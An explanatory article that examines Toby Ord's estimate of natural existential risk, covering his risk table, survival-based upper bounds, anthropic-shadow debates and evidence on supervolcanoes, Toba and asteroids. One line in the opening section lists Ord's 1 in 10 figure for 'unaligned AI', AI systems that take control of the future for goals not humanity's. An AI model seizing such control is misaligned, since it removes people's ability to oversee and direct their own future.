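# Toby Ord's estimate of natural existential risk: 1 in 10,000 per century

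## What Ord's table says and what its numbers mean

Natural existential risk is the chance that a natural event, such as an asteroid impact or an enormous volcanic eruption, permanently destroys humanity's prospects. A much-cited estimate comes from *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord on threats to humanity's long-term future. Ord put the natural risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10,000 and the risk from human activity at about 1 in 6, with artificial intelligence (AI) as the largest part of the human risk.

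### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk of such a catastrophe. Extinction is the plainest case, but Ord includes two others. In an unrecoverable collapse, civilisation disappears everywhere and the survivors never rebuild it. In an unrecoverable dystopia, people live on in a failed world with no way out.

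It also excludes many terrible disasters. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe and perhaps one in ten worldwide. Ord told the Future of Life Institute, in its podcast *The Precipice* (2020), that even this did not really pose an existential risk, since civilisation in Europe did not collapse. A volcanic winter that starved a billion people would fall outside his 1 in 10,000 if the survivors eventually recovered.

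People who repeat Ord's numbers often present them as odds of extinction. Examples include the headline of *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), an article on the news site Phys.org, and an interviewer reading the table aloud to Ord in Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Ord's definitions also count collapse, so the chance of extinction cannot exceed the printed figure and may be much lower.

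*Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries, which is direct evidence about extinction. It is weaker evidence about the permanent loss of civilisation, since farming began only some 10,000 years ago. The researcher Michael Aird notes in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) that Ord accepts this limit.

### The rows and their sum

Ord uses "natural" only for risks from natural processes that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, because past survival is evidence only about such risks. His table has three rows for these risks and a total, all of which Aird's database of existential risk estimates (2020) reproduces. The last column is calculated by division.

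| Natural source | Chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years | Share of the three rows' sum |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | about 99% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 0.001% |
| Total natural risk | 1 in 10,000 | |

The human-made rows cover the same hundred years:

- 1 in 10: unaligned AI, Ord's label for AI systems that take control of the future in pursuit of goals that are not humanity's
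- 1 in 30 each: engineered pandemics; unforeseen human-made risks
- 1 in 50: other human-made risks, nanotechnology among them
- 1 in 1,000 each: nuclear war; climate change; other environmental damage
- 1 in 10,000: "naturally" arising pandemics
- Total: 1 in 6

In units of 1 in 10,000, the natural rows add up to 1 + 0.01 + 0.00001, or about 1.01. Almost all of that total comes from the supervolcano row. Making that row ten times smaller would lower the total to about 1 in 90,000, while making the stellar row a thousand times larger would raise it by only about 1%.

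Ord lists naturally arising pandemics among the human-made risks because modern travel and crowding may have changed how diseases arise and spread, which makes humanity's long record of survival a less reliable guide to them. Counting them as natural, in the everyday sense of the word, would double the natural total to about 2 in 10,000, still far below his estimate of 1 in 6 for total existential risk.

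Ord's table gives unforeseen human-made risks their own row, at 1 in 30, but has no such row for natural risks. Yet scientists discovered many of the known natural threats only in the past century, and Ord told Wiblin and colleagues in an interview that he saw no particular sign of the list running out. His explanation of the natural total suggests that it includes undiscovered hazards anyway. He argued in the same interview that humanity's survival so far limits all natural risk together, "including ones that we haven't yet discovered", and he put that limit at not much more than 1 in 10,000 per century.

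If the total does include unknown hazards, rounding leaves room for them, even though the known rows already add up to about the printed total. Rounded to the nearest power of ten, anything up to about 3.2 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 10,000, so undiscovered hazards could add roughly 2 in 10,000, twice the supervolcano row, without changing the printed total. The close match between rows and total is therefore poor evidence that the list of hazards is complete.

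Ord's *The Precipice Revisited*, an update on how the risks had changed, came out almost four years after the book. It discusses climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI, but gives no new figures for asteroids, volcanoes or exploding stars.

### Measurement and judgement

The figures in the table are Ord's own opinions, not measured frequencies. In his chapters on the separate risks, he reports what he calls the scientific numbers, such as astronomers' odds that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across will hit the Earth within a century. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he had tried to "cordon off" his subjective estimates in the table, and that a reader of the chapters need not feel compelled to accept those estimates.

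For supervolcanoes, the chance of an eruption is much higher than the chance of an existential catastrophe. A super-eruption throws out more than about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, and the scientific estimate of one happening in the next century is about 1 in 200. Ord's figure for an existential catastrophe from one is fifty times smaller, because he expects humanity to survive nearly all of them. Geologists can study how often super-eruptions happen, but humanity's chance of surviving one is much harder to study because no modern society has been through one.

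Ord said he gave numbers because it would be "almost irresponsible" to write a whole book on these risks and describe them only in words. "Serious" might mean one in a million, like the risk of dying on a drive to the shops, which is still enough to justify a seatbelt, or it might mean a risk thousands of times higher.

The result is a credence, a degree of belief given the evidence. Measuring a frequency would require data from many comparable centuries, some of them ending in catastrophe, and no such data exist. One reader replied to Aird's post that it is basically meaningless to call credences like these accurate or inaccurate, since too few of the events will ever occur to check them. At best, one could test Ord's forecasts on other subjects and hope that his skill carried over. Aird answered that people can still criticise a credence as more or less reasonable. That seems right for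 the natural rows, where anyone can inspect part of the evidence and question how Ord got from it to the final figure.

Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, when humanity loses its potential, which may come well before anyone dies. For an asteroid, this would be the last moment when deflection or food storage could still have worked. The dating can determine whether a climate catastrophe falls within the century, because the worst effects of climate change lag far behind their causes. It matters less for natural risks than for human-made ones, because moving the window by a few years or decades hardly changes the odds of a hazard that strikes at a roughly steady rate.

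The other convention is that the estimates allow for humanity's likely response. For his 1 in 6 estimate, Ord assumed that people would recognize the dangers and act on them to some extent. His best guess was about 1 in 3 under "business as usual", in which the world mostly continues to ignore the risks. He kept 1 in 6 as his main estimate because a probability normally means a best guess about what will happen, and because business as usual is hard to define.

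Natural hazards can account for almost none of the gap between 1 in 3 and 1 in 6. Even if neglect made the natural risk ten times higher, the total risk would rise by only about a tenth of a percentage point. When Wiblin and colleagues asked what efforts he had in mind, Ord talked about AI and engineered pandemics, where he expects near misses to alarm people into action.

### How precise the figures are

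Ord writes in the table's caption that the estimates "should be treated as representing the right order of magnitude" and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For the natural total, a factor of 3 either way gives a range of about 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 3,300.

These are nearly the same claim. As the same reader pointed out under Aird's post, many of the estimates look rounded to the nearest power of ten, and all the natural ones do. On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between 10^k and 10^(k+1) is 10^(k+½), or about 3.16 × 10^k. If the true value were more than a factor of about 3.16 above or below the printed one, it would have rounded to a different power of ten.

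Aird thought this claimed too much. His first reaction was "Only a factor of 3?!", and he added that for existential risks, uncertainty about orders of magnitude may remain appropriate even after a decade of research. He allowed that Ord might have meant only that an error of a factor of 3 would be unsurprising, and that larger errors are possible too. The word "easily" fits that reading, but the phrase about the right order of magnitude fits it less well. Aird was all the more surprised because Ord has argued, in the book and in earlier papers, that anyone estimating a risk should allow for the chance that their own model or argument is wrong.

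For asteroids, Ord's caption is defensible. Astronomers can count the large objects and calculate their paths, and the chance of a catastrophe from an impact can't be higher than the chance of a big enough impact. Whether humanity would pull through is still a matter of judgement. An older report, Pamlin and Armstrong's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), offers a rough check. It estimated the chance of "infinite impact" from each of several hazards over a hundred years, meaning that all human life ends or that civilisation collapses and never recovers, which is close to Ord's own definition. Aird's database lists its asteroid figure as 0.00013%, or 1.3 in a million, against Ord's 1 in a million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since Aird warns that people making these estimates had often seen one another's work.

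The caption is much harder to defend for supervolcanoes. Pamlin and Armstrong's figure is 0.00003%, or about 1 in 3.3 million, and Ord's 1 in 10,000 is more than 300 times higher. The comparison doesn't show which is closer to the truth, but at least one must be wrong by a factor of about 18 (the square root of the gap) or more. Supervolcanoes make up 99% of the sum of the natural risks, so that sum is no more precise than the supervolcano estimate. With Pamlin and Armstrong's two figures in place of Ord's, natural risk falls to about 1.6 in a million, most of it from asteroids.

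Estimates for natural pandemics are similarly scattered. Aird's database lists a median estimate of 0.05%, from a 2008 conference survey, for human extinction by 2100 from the single biggest natural pandemic. Pamlin and Armstrong gave 0.0001%. Ord's 0.01% is a fifth of the survey median and a hundred times Pamlin and Armstrong's figure. Differences in what people were estimating explain some of that spread, but probably not all of it.

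*Exaggerating the risks*, a series of critical essays, argues in its instalment on Ord's treatment of biological threats that probabilities of this kind can be 1 in 10 billion or far smaller, so Ord should give a solid argument for stopping at 1 in 10,000. The essay uses COVID-19 as an example, saying that hardly anyone believes 10,000 reruns of that pandemic would include one existential catastrophe. This example is weaker than the argument, because Ord's estimate covers every natural pandemic in a century, including ones far deadlier than COVID-19. It is still fair to ask why Ord stopped at 1 in 10,000, and equally fair to ask this about his estimate for supervolcanoes, which is the same figure and accounts for almost all of his total for natural risk.

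Humanity's survival for 2,000 centuries makes it hard to believe that the natural risk of extinction is very much higher than Ord's total, but it doesn't rule out a much lower risk. A risk of 1 in a million per century would fit that record at least as well as 1 in 10,000.

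## What 200,000 years of survival shows

The argument from survival has four premises:

1. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries.
2. Throughout that time, natural hazards had some average chance per century of wiping the species out.
3. If that chance had been high, humanity would almost certainly have died out long ago.
4. The chance is no higher now than it was for earlier humans.

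Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, so the natural risk of extinction over the next century is probably low. This includes the risk from undiscovered hazards, since they could also have caused extinction during that time.

### From survival to an upper bound

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) express the argument mathematically in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They assume a constant extinction rate μ, the chance of extinction per year, so the chance that humanity survives for longer than t years is e^(−μt). Even a modest risk makes survival unlikely over a long enough time. If the risk is 1% per century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries, or 200,000 years, is 0.99^2000, which is about 2 in a billion.

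Fossil evidence from many groups of species fits a constant extinction rate fairly well. If the rate has varied, the same calculation still gives an upper limit on its average over the whole period.

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" calculates how probable humanity's 200,000 years of survival would be at a given extinction rate, then divides that by the probability at a rate near zero (1 in 100 million per year). The result, called the relative likelihood, is one in a million at an annual rate of 1 in 14,000, so the paper concludes that the true rate is "almost guaranteed" to be lower. At 1 in 87,000, the relative likelihood is 1 in 10, and the true rate is only "likely" to be lower. Over a century, these bounds are about 1 in 145 and 1 in 870.

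Counting from an earlier date gives tighter bounds. The genus *Homo*, which also includes Neanderthals and *Homo erectus*, goes back about 2 million years. Its survival lowers the 1-in-10 bound to 1 in 870,000 per year, or 1 in 8,700 per century. The table gives the formula's results for four starting points that the authors consider. Its last column gives the probability of survival if the risk were 1 in 10,000 per century, Ord's figure for total natural risk.

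| Start of the record | Years | Bound per century, relative likelihood 1 in a million | Bound per century, relative likelihood 1 in 10 | Chance of surviving so long at 1 in 10,000 per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 145 | 1 in 870 | 82% |
| *Homo sapiens*, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 230 | 1 in 1,370 | 73% |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 430 | 1 in 2,550 | 56% |
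| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 1,450 | 1 in 8,700 | 14% |

The chance that the true rate is above the bound depends on both the relative likelihood and what someone believed before looking at the record, so a relative likelihood of 1 in 10 doesn't mean a 10% chance. Someone with strong independent reasons to expect a high rate could still think it fairly probable.

Ord gives different numbers in *The Precipice*. He is extremely confident that the risk is below 0.34% per century, and his best guess is that it is below 0.05%. The numbers differ mostly because of the cut-off chosen for how improbable humanity's survival could have been. At 0.34%, or about 1 in 290, humanity would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting 2,000 centuries, which falls between the two cut-offs used in the paper. At 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, one extinction would be expected over that time, and humanity would have had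 a 37% chance of surviving. In an earlier talk, *Will we cause our own extinction?*, Ord (2015) used the fossil record to set looser limits of 1% and "probably" 0.1% per century.

### Telling 1 in 10,000 from zero

All these figures are upper bounds, and Ord's total of 1 in 10,000 is well below the ones for *Homo sapiens*. At that level of risk, humanity had an 82% chance of surviving 2,000 centuries, compared with 100% at zero risk. Survival therefore favours zero risk over Ord's figure by only about 1.2 to 1. This is very weak evidence, so the reasons for choosing 1 in 10,000 over a smaller number have to come from somewhere else.

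The survival of the genus *Homo* is a harder test of the estimate. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, the genus would have only a 14% chance of surviving 20,000 centuries, so the evidence favours a rate near zero by about 7 to 1. But a genus can outlast some of its species, as *Homo* outlasted *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals. The longer record is therefore a poor guide to the fate of any one species, though it's better evidence about catastrophes that would kill every kind of human at once.

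Some statistical rules give a single best estimate for a failure that has never happened. In his critique *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute uses one that puts the chance per period at 1/(3n) after n periods without a failure. This gives about 1 in 6,000 per century for 200,000 years of survival, which is not far from Ord's total, but 1 in 60,000 for 2 million years. Because the estimate depends heavily on when one starts counting, the agreement gives little support to Ord's figure.

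### Whether survivors can trust the record

However high the risk was, anyone who checks will find that their ancestors survived, because only survivors can examine the record. This bias is called an observation selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years doesn't by itself rule out catastrophes that typically sterilise a region of space every 10,000 years, because Earth might have been very lucky.

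Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by looking at when Earth formed. If sterilising catastrophes were frequent, nearly all civilisations would arise on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe had time to strike. Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years, or 1 in 10 million per century. This limit covers only events that permanently sterilise a planet, so it excludes an eruption that killed every human but left other species alive.

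*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) is named for the catastrophes that no observer could find in their own past. Its basic model had already appeared in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007). Suppose an enormous eruption has a 50% chance of happening in some period, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 100 Earths, 50 have the eruption, and people survive on five of them. The other 50 have no eruption. Of the 55 Earths that still have people, only five, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. Anyone who took 1 in 11 for the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

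The error grows as the event becomes deadlier. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history. If they are right, this undermines the survival argument, which uses history to estimate the risk of such events.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their bounds. They added a second random time to the model, which was how long humans take to become observers (a species able to collect and analyse data about its own past). They then recalculated the likelihoods, assuming that humans had become observers before dying out.

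In the simplest version, a single chance step, such as a mutation that makes complex language possible, turns early humans into observers and is equally likely to happen in any year. If the step is extremely rare, the likelihood of the record changes from e^(−μt) to e^(−μt) × (1 + μt). This makes high extinction rates slightly less implausible. The bound of 1 in 870 per century loosens to about 1 in 510, and the bound of 1 in 145 to about 1 in 120. The change is small because, when extinction usually comes quickly, the few species that become observers do so early. If a species typically lasted 1,000 years, its observers would typically look back on about 1,000 years of history, not 200,000.

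If humans need a fixed time of exactly τ years to become observers, only the years after that count as evidence, and the likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t−τ)). If τ is the full 200,000 years, the likelihood is 1 whatever the extinction rate μ, so survival is no evidence about that rate.

The paper rejects the assumption that observers always take 200,000 years to appear, because nearly all biological and cultural processes involve some chance. If that assumption were true and extinction came every 10,000 years on average, the paper puts the probability of humanity surviving long enough for observers to appear at 1 in 200 million. It argues that anyone willing to accept such a fluke should also allow that observers might have emerged unusually fast, and that it would be overconfident to give that a chance below 1 in 200 million. The correct figure for survival is e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million,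 which slightly strengthens the argument by making the fluke even rarer.

If observers can appear only after a long series of chance steps, the total wait is close to fixed. Ord and his co-authors needed 16 steps in a row to make a 200,000-year record typical at an extinction risk of 1 in 145 per century. With that many steps, the chance of observers appearing within the first 10,000 years was less than one in a trillion, and they think nobody should be that sure observers couldn't appear so early. They also cite archaeological evidence that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

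That shows art and tools could come early, but science is a harder case. Baum notes that the favourable climate of the last 10,000 years may have been crucial for civilisation, and waiting for the right climate would be more like a fixed delay than a lucky mutation. But there was an earlier warm period between about 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, so this delay need not have lasted the full 200,000 years.

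In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas makes the more radical reply that the original bounds never needed correcting. He objects that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take it as given that humans became observers before dying out, when that fact is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. The full evidence is that humans have survived for t years and became observers within that time. Its probability is e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance that humans become observers within t years if they survive. The second factor doesn't depend on the extinction rate μ, so it cancels out when one compares different rates. This gives the original bounds, even with a fixed waiting time.

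The same reasoning removes the factor of 5.5. A history of 11 periods might include one with an eruption that people survived and ten without an eruption. If the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 per period, the probability of this history is 0.1 × (1/2)^11. If the chance is 1 in 11, the probability is 0.1 × (1/11) × (10/11)^10, which is about 70 times higher. The 0.1 chance of surviving the eruption appears in both, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and the observed frequency is still the best guide.

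Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth. Her existence never depended on Earth avoiding catastrophe, so she can clearly treat humanity's long survival as evidence of low risk. Humans have the same information about Earth's history, and Thomas sees no reason for them to draw a different conclusion.

His algebra is sound, but he acknowledges that the case rests on a disputed choice about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. This matters because the number of people who ever live depends on whether a catastrophe happens. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier online post, also argued against correcting for anthropic shadow. *A Pin and a Balloon*, a paper on runaway global warming, accepts the shadow but estimates that it usually shortens Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves at least millions of years. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues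 that he doesn't actively use anthropic reasoning in the book, though he admitted that some theories of it could cause problems for his claims.

### Evidence from other species

Extinction rates for other mammals provide a check that depends much less on human luck, since the extinction of another mammal species millions of years ago would rarely have stopped humans from evolving. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report fossil estimates as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which is about 1 in 5,600 per century for a single species. Another fossil estimate is equivalent to 1 in 25,000 per century. A disputed method based on genetic family trees gives a rate as low as 1 in 430,000. All of these rates are below the 1 in 870 bound from *Homo sapiens*, but the highest is above the 1 in 8,700 bound from the genus *Homo*.

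Hominins, meaning humans and their extinct close relatives, are a closer comparison. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. At a constant extinction rate, these lifespans imply a risk of roughly 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 14,000 per century, close to Ord's total. But species disappear for many reasons, including slow environmental change and competition with their neighbours, and *Homo sapiens* probably drove some of its relatives extinct. Few of those causes threaten a species that lives on every continent, so the hominin rate probably overstates the danger to people now.

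In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests that humans now live in so many environments that probably only a mass extinction could wipe them out. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review of possible causes, *Extinction of the human species*, counts five events in the last 500 million years that each destroyed more than 75% of species. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the same five over 541 million years, a rate of roughly 1 in a million per century. Including 13 smaller mass extinctions raises the rate to about 1 in 300,000.

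If Ord is right that only such events could kill everyone, the natural risk of extinction is about 30 to 100 times lower than his total natural risk. In that case, either permanent collapse makes up most of that total, or the total is too high.

### Whether the risk has stayed the same

All these calculations assume that natural hazards are no more dangerous to people now than they were to earlier humans. Baum disputes this. He accepts that the hazards themselves have probably changed little, since it would be an odd coincidence if they had intensified just as civilisation appeared, but he argues that humanity has changed far more. The solar storm of 1859 disrupted telegraph systems. A similar storm would have done almost nothing to hunter-gatherers, but today it could damage power grids and satellites. A government might now mistake a small asteroid exploding in the air for a nuclear attack.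 Events like these could have happened many times in the past 200,000 years without hurting anyone.

Ord had told Wiblin and colleagues the opposite two years earlier: "If anything's changed, it's that we're more robust against them." Humans spent about 130,000 of the last 200,000 years in Africa alone, where a single disaster might have threatened everybody. They have since spread across the world, and they now grow many more kinds of crops and have technologies that earlier humans lacked. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues leave these advantages out of their calculation because a fall in the risk would only make their upper bound more conservative.

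Baum thinks that some natural hazards may now have a high probability of causing extinction. He names pandemics, which travel and crowded cities help to spread, and a nuclear war started by mistake after an asteroid explosion or a solar storm. These examples count against treating every natural hazard as constant, but they barely change Ord's natural total, because he lists pandemics and nuclear war among the human-made risks. Ord has the stronger case about extinction from the direct effects of impacts and eruptions. Baum's example of how modern life could make people easier to wipe out is a hypothetical future population with no subsistence farmers, struck by a disaster that only subsistence farmers could survive. He also accepts that humanity's long survival makes it unlikely that any common natural hazard is impossible to survive.

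Baum is right that the long record is of little use for estimating the risk of collapse. Applying the same formula to the roughly 100 centuries since farming began gives a 1-in-10 bound of about 1 in 44 per century, some 20 times weaker than the bound on extinction. Global industrial civilisation is at most a few centuries old, too young for the method to give a useful limit.

A collapse is existential only if the survivors never rebuild. Baum reports that Ord and Bostrom both expect recovery in most cases, while he and his colleagues were less optimistic in earlier work, and he says that researchers have barely studied the question. Collapse adds little to natural existential risk if recovery is nearly certain, and the bounds on extinction then cover most of that risk. If recovery is doubtful, much of the risk may come from disasters that humanity's long survival doesn't help estimate.

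Ord defines natural risks as those that have stayed constant or fallen, but this doesn't solve the problem. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if modern conditions have more than doubled a natural risk, most of that risk now comes from human circumstances. That is a reasonable way to divide the causes, but Ord's table counts the whole supervolcano risk as natural. If dependence on global trade has made a volcanic winter more likely to permanently end civilisation, that risk no longer meets his definition, and 200,000 years of survival put no limit on the added risk.

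## From hazard frequencies to the three natural estimates

Each natural row in Ord's table combines two numbers: the chance that an event happens within the century, and the chance that it permanently ends humanity's prospects if it does:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(existential catastrophe | event)

Geologists and astronomers can estimate how often a hazard occurs from eruption deposits, orbits and counts of stars. Its severity, meaning the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe, is mostly a matter of judgement. Dividing Ord's risk estimate for a hazard by the hazard's frequency gives the severity his estimate implies.

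| Event | Chance per century | Ord's estimate | Implied chance that the event is existential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-eruption | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Impact by an asteroid or comet over 10 km across | about 1 in 1.5 million, nearly all from comets | 1 in 1 million | over 100%, so smaller bodies must contribute |
| Stellar explosion that badly damages the ozone layer | about 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 600 |

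Eruptions and impacts threaten people far away in much the same way. Their direct destruction is regional, but particles that reach the stratosphere spread around the world and stay there for months or years, too high for rain to wash them out. They block sunlight, which cools the surface and reduces rainfall. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that cooling is the main danger, because it shortens the growing season for crops.

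*Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* describes the same path to a global food shortage and also covers nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun. The harm would be uneven, and some climate models of nuclear winter suggest that Southern Hemisphere islands would suffer less than the northern continents. This matters for Ord's estimates because a collapse that spared even a few countries would not be existential.

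### Supervolcanoes

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list two very different estimates of how often super-eruptions happen. The newer one, published by Jonathan Rougier and co-workers in 2018, is one every 17,000 years (95% range 5,200 to 48,000 years), or about 1 in 170 per century. The older one is one every 1.1 million years, or 1 in 11,000 per century. If the older estimate were right, Ord's 1 in 10,000 would be too high even if every super-eruption were existential.

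The geological record of the last 100,000 years favours the newer estimate. Baum names four eruptions in that period that reached the threshold: Toba in Indonesia, Taupo in New Zealand, Aira in Japan and Atitlán in Guatemala. The newer estimate predicts about six, and the older one about 0.1.

Super-eruptions occur on average once every 17,000 years, so humans have lived through about a dozen in 200,000 years. Humanity had a 78% chance of surviving all twelve if each had a 1 in 50 chance of causing extinction, but only an 11% chance if each had a 1 in 6 chance. Our survival therefore counts against super-eruptions being very deadly, but we can't use it to distinguish a 1 in 50 chance of extinction from a 1 in 5,000 chance.

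At Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century, the expected number of natural existential catastrophes over the 2,000 centuries *Homo sapiens* has existed is 2,000 × 1/10,000, or 0.2, so it is no surprise that there hasn't been one. One objection to the estimate was that our species should have had 20 already, but this confuses a risk per century with a risk per year.

The fossil record supports a better version of the objection. Ord's supervolcano figure is about 100 times the rate of the five largest mass extinctions, whatever their cause. If super-eruptions have always been about as common as they are now, about 30,000 have occurred in the past 541 million years. If 1 in 50 had caused a mass extinction, eruptions alone would have caused more than 600, but palaeontologists count 18 mass extinctions in total.

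Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that the volcanic events linked to mass extinctions were flood basalts, which are far larger outpourings of lava than super-eruptions. These happen once every 20 to 30 million years, or between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 300,000 per century. Even if every flood basalt caused an existential catastrophe, flood basalts would account for at most a twentieth of Ord's figure. Nearly all of the rest would have to come from super-eruptions that spare most species but permanently end civilisation, and the fossil record can't rule those out.

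### What happened after Toba

Toba, the largest eruption humans have lived through, is the best-studied case. It happened about 74,000 years ago and threw out roughly ten times the mass needed to count as a super-eruption. Some researchers once thought it had nearly wiped humans out, because human DNA seemed to show a sharp fall in population at about that time. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the dates of the eruption and the population fall no longer appear to match.

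Other evidence supports the same conclusion. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, people in South Africa thrived both before and after the eruption, and most great apes show no population crash from the period, except possibly eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. They warned that this evidence couldn't rule out a severe but short disaster followed by a fast recovery. A more detailed record, in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, makes such a disaster less likely, at least in eastern Africa. It can distinguish changes within a single year and indicates modest cooling and an acute drought that lasted less than two years.

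Survival alone is weak evidence here, since even at Ord's odds humanity would survive 49 out of 50 super-eruptions. The mild effects are more informative. If the largest eruption in human history caused only a brief drought where many people lived, smaller super-eruptions may pose little danger of extinction.

But Toba may not be typical. Estimates of the sulphur dioxide it put into the stratosphere run from 70 million to 6,600 million tonnes, and sulphur matters more for cooling than the volume of rock. *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba's last volcanic activity* also challenges the usual picture of a single eruption lasting only weeks. If the phases were far enough apart, people at the time never faced the full amount of sulphur at once.

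### How much a super-eruption could cool the world

Climate models of tropical super-eruptions have produced from about 2°C to more than 8°C of global cooling. McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues (2024), in *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions?*, attribute most of this range to the size of the droplets that form from sulphur dioxide. The same mass of sulphur blocks less sunlight in large droplets than in small ones.

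They assume that droplet radius grows in proportion to M^k, where M is the mass of sulphur dioxide. If extra sulphur only makes more droplets, their size stays the same and k = 0. If it all condenses onto existing droplets, each droplet's volume grows in proportion to M and its radius grows as the cube root of M, so k = 1/3.

The layer's optical thickness, a measure of how strongly it scatters and absorbs light, is proportional to mass divided by radius, or M^(1−k). The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines released about 18 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide and cooled the world by about 0.3°C. An eruption that released 2,000 million tonnes would produce a layer about 111 times as optically thick as Pinatubo's if k = 0, but only about 23 times if k = 1/3.

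McGraw and colleagues simulated 28 combinations of sulphur mass and droplet size. The results ranged from extreme cooling to global warming, which is possible because large droplets also trap heat leaving the Earth. To narrow the range, the team compared simulations of the 1257 eruption of Samalas, in Indonesia, with temperatures reconstructed from tree rings. They concluded that cooling is unlikely to exceed 1.5°C no matter how much sulphur an eruption releases.

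This limit is a best estimate, and the most pessimistic droplet curve in the same paper allows about 5°C of cooling. The online analysis *Supervolcanoes tail risk has been exaggerated* uses that curve to put the chance of an eruption causing at least 5°C of cooling at 3.38 × 10^−8 per year, or about 1 in 300,000 per century. Its estimate of near-term extinction risk is a million times lower, at about 1 in 300 billion per century. This implies that only one in a million such eruptions would kill everyone. Like Ord's 1 in 50, that fraction is not a measurement. The analysis also leaves out extinctions that follow a collapse of civilisation.

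The volcanologist Mike Cassidy replied that he doubted the 1.5°C limit. Temperature records suggest that much smaller eruptions, such as one around the year 540, caused more cooling than that, although those records mostly cover northern summers. Super-eruptions may also release their sulphur in bursts over several years, which would change the size of the droplets. He still agreed that the risk of extinction from an eruption on its own is "extremely extremely low". He worried more about how people would respond, for example with export bans or wars over scarce food.

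### Whether 1 in 50 is reasonable

Ord's figure therefore depends mainly on permanent collapse. In *The Precipice*, he notes that the world has only about six months of food reserves and that a super-eruption could starve billions of people. The latest super-eruption was at Taupo about 25,400 years ago, so no farming society has experienced one. Warning could also be poor. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that if magma began moving under Yellowstone, nobody would know whether to expect a super-eruption in one year or in 70, because scientists have never watched the build-up to one.

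For a super-eruption to have a 1 in 50 chance of being existential, something like 1 in 5 super-eruptions would have to cause global civilisation to collapse, and 1 in 10 of those collapses would have to be permanent. Both numbers look high. If McGraw and colleagues are right about the 1.5°C limit, super-eruptions may cool the planet little more than the largest eruptions of the past 2,000 years, which civilisation survived. Raiter, McGraw and Polvani (2025) also cite work suggesting that severe drought and flood risks were limited to certain areas even after the largest eruptions in recorded history. Those eruptions were much smaller than Toba, so this evidence is only indirect.

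A chance of 1 in 500 seems easier to defend than 1 in 50. It would lower the figure in the supervolcano row to about 1 in 100,000. Ord published his estimate four years before the new modelling, and the case for such a high figure has weakened since.

### Asteroids and comets

Impacts are the best-measured hazard. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues in 2020 that astronomers knew of four near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, and believed they had found them all. They had also found about 95% of an estimated 920 asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres across. Astronomers estimate how many remain undiscovered by measuring how quickly new discoveries tail off. In 2022, Baum reported that none of the known objects was on course to hit the Earth.

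An asteroid over 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once every 1.5 million centuries on average. The known ones will all miss during the next hundred years, so Ord puts the chance for this century at no more than about 1 in 150 million. Most of his 1 in 1,000,000 estimate for existential risk from asteroids and comets must therefore come from something other than these impacts.

Comets are the main candidate. They hit the Earth about 100 times less often than asteroids overall, but a larger share of them are very big. Ord says that comets and asteroids more than 10 kilometres across are about equally likely to hit in an average century. Tracking hasn't reduced the risk from comets as it has for asteroids, because comets come in from the outer solar system on long orbits and are hard to see until late. They also tend to arrive faster, and doubling an object's speed quadruples its kinetic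 energy.

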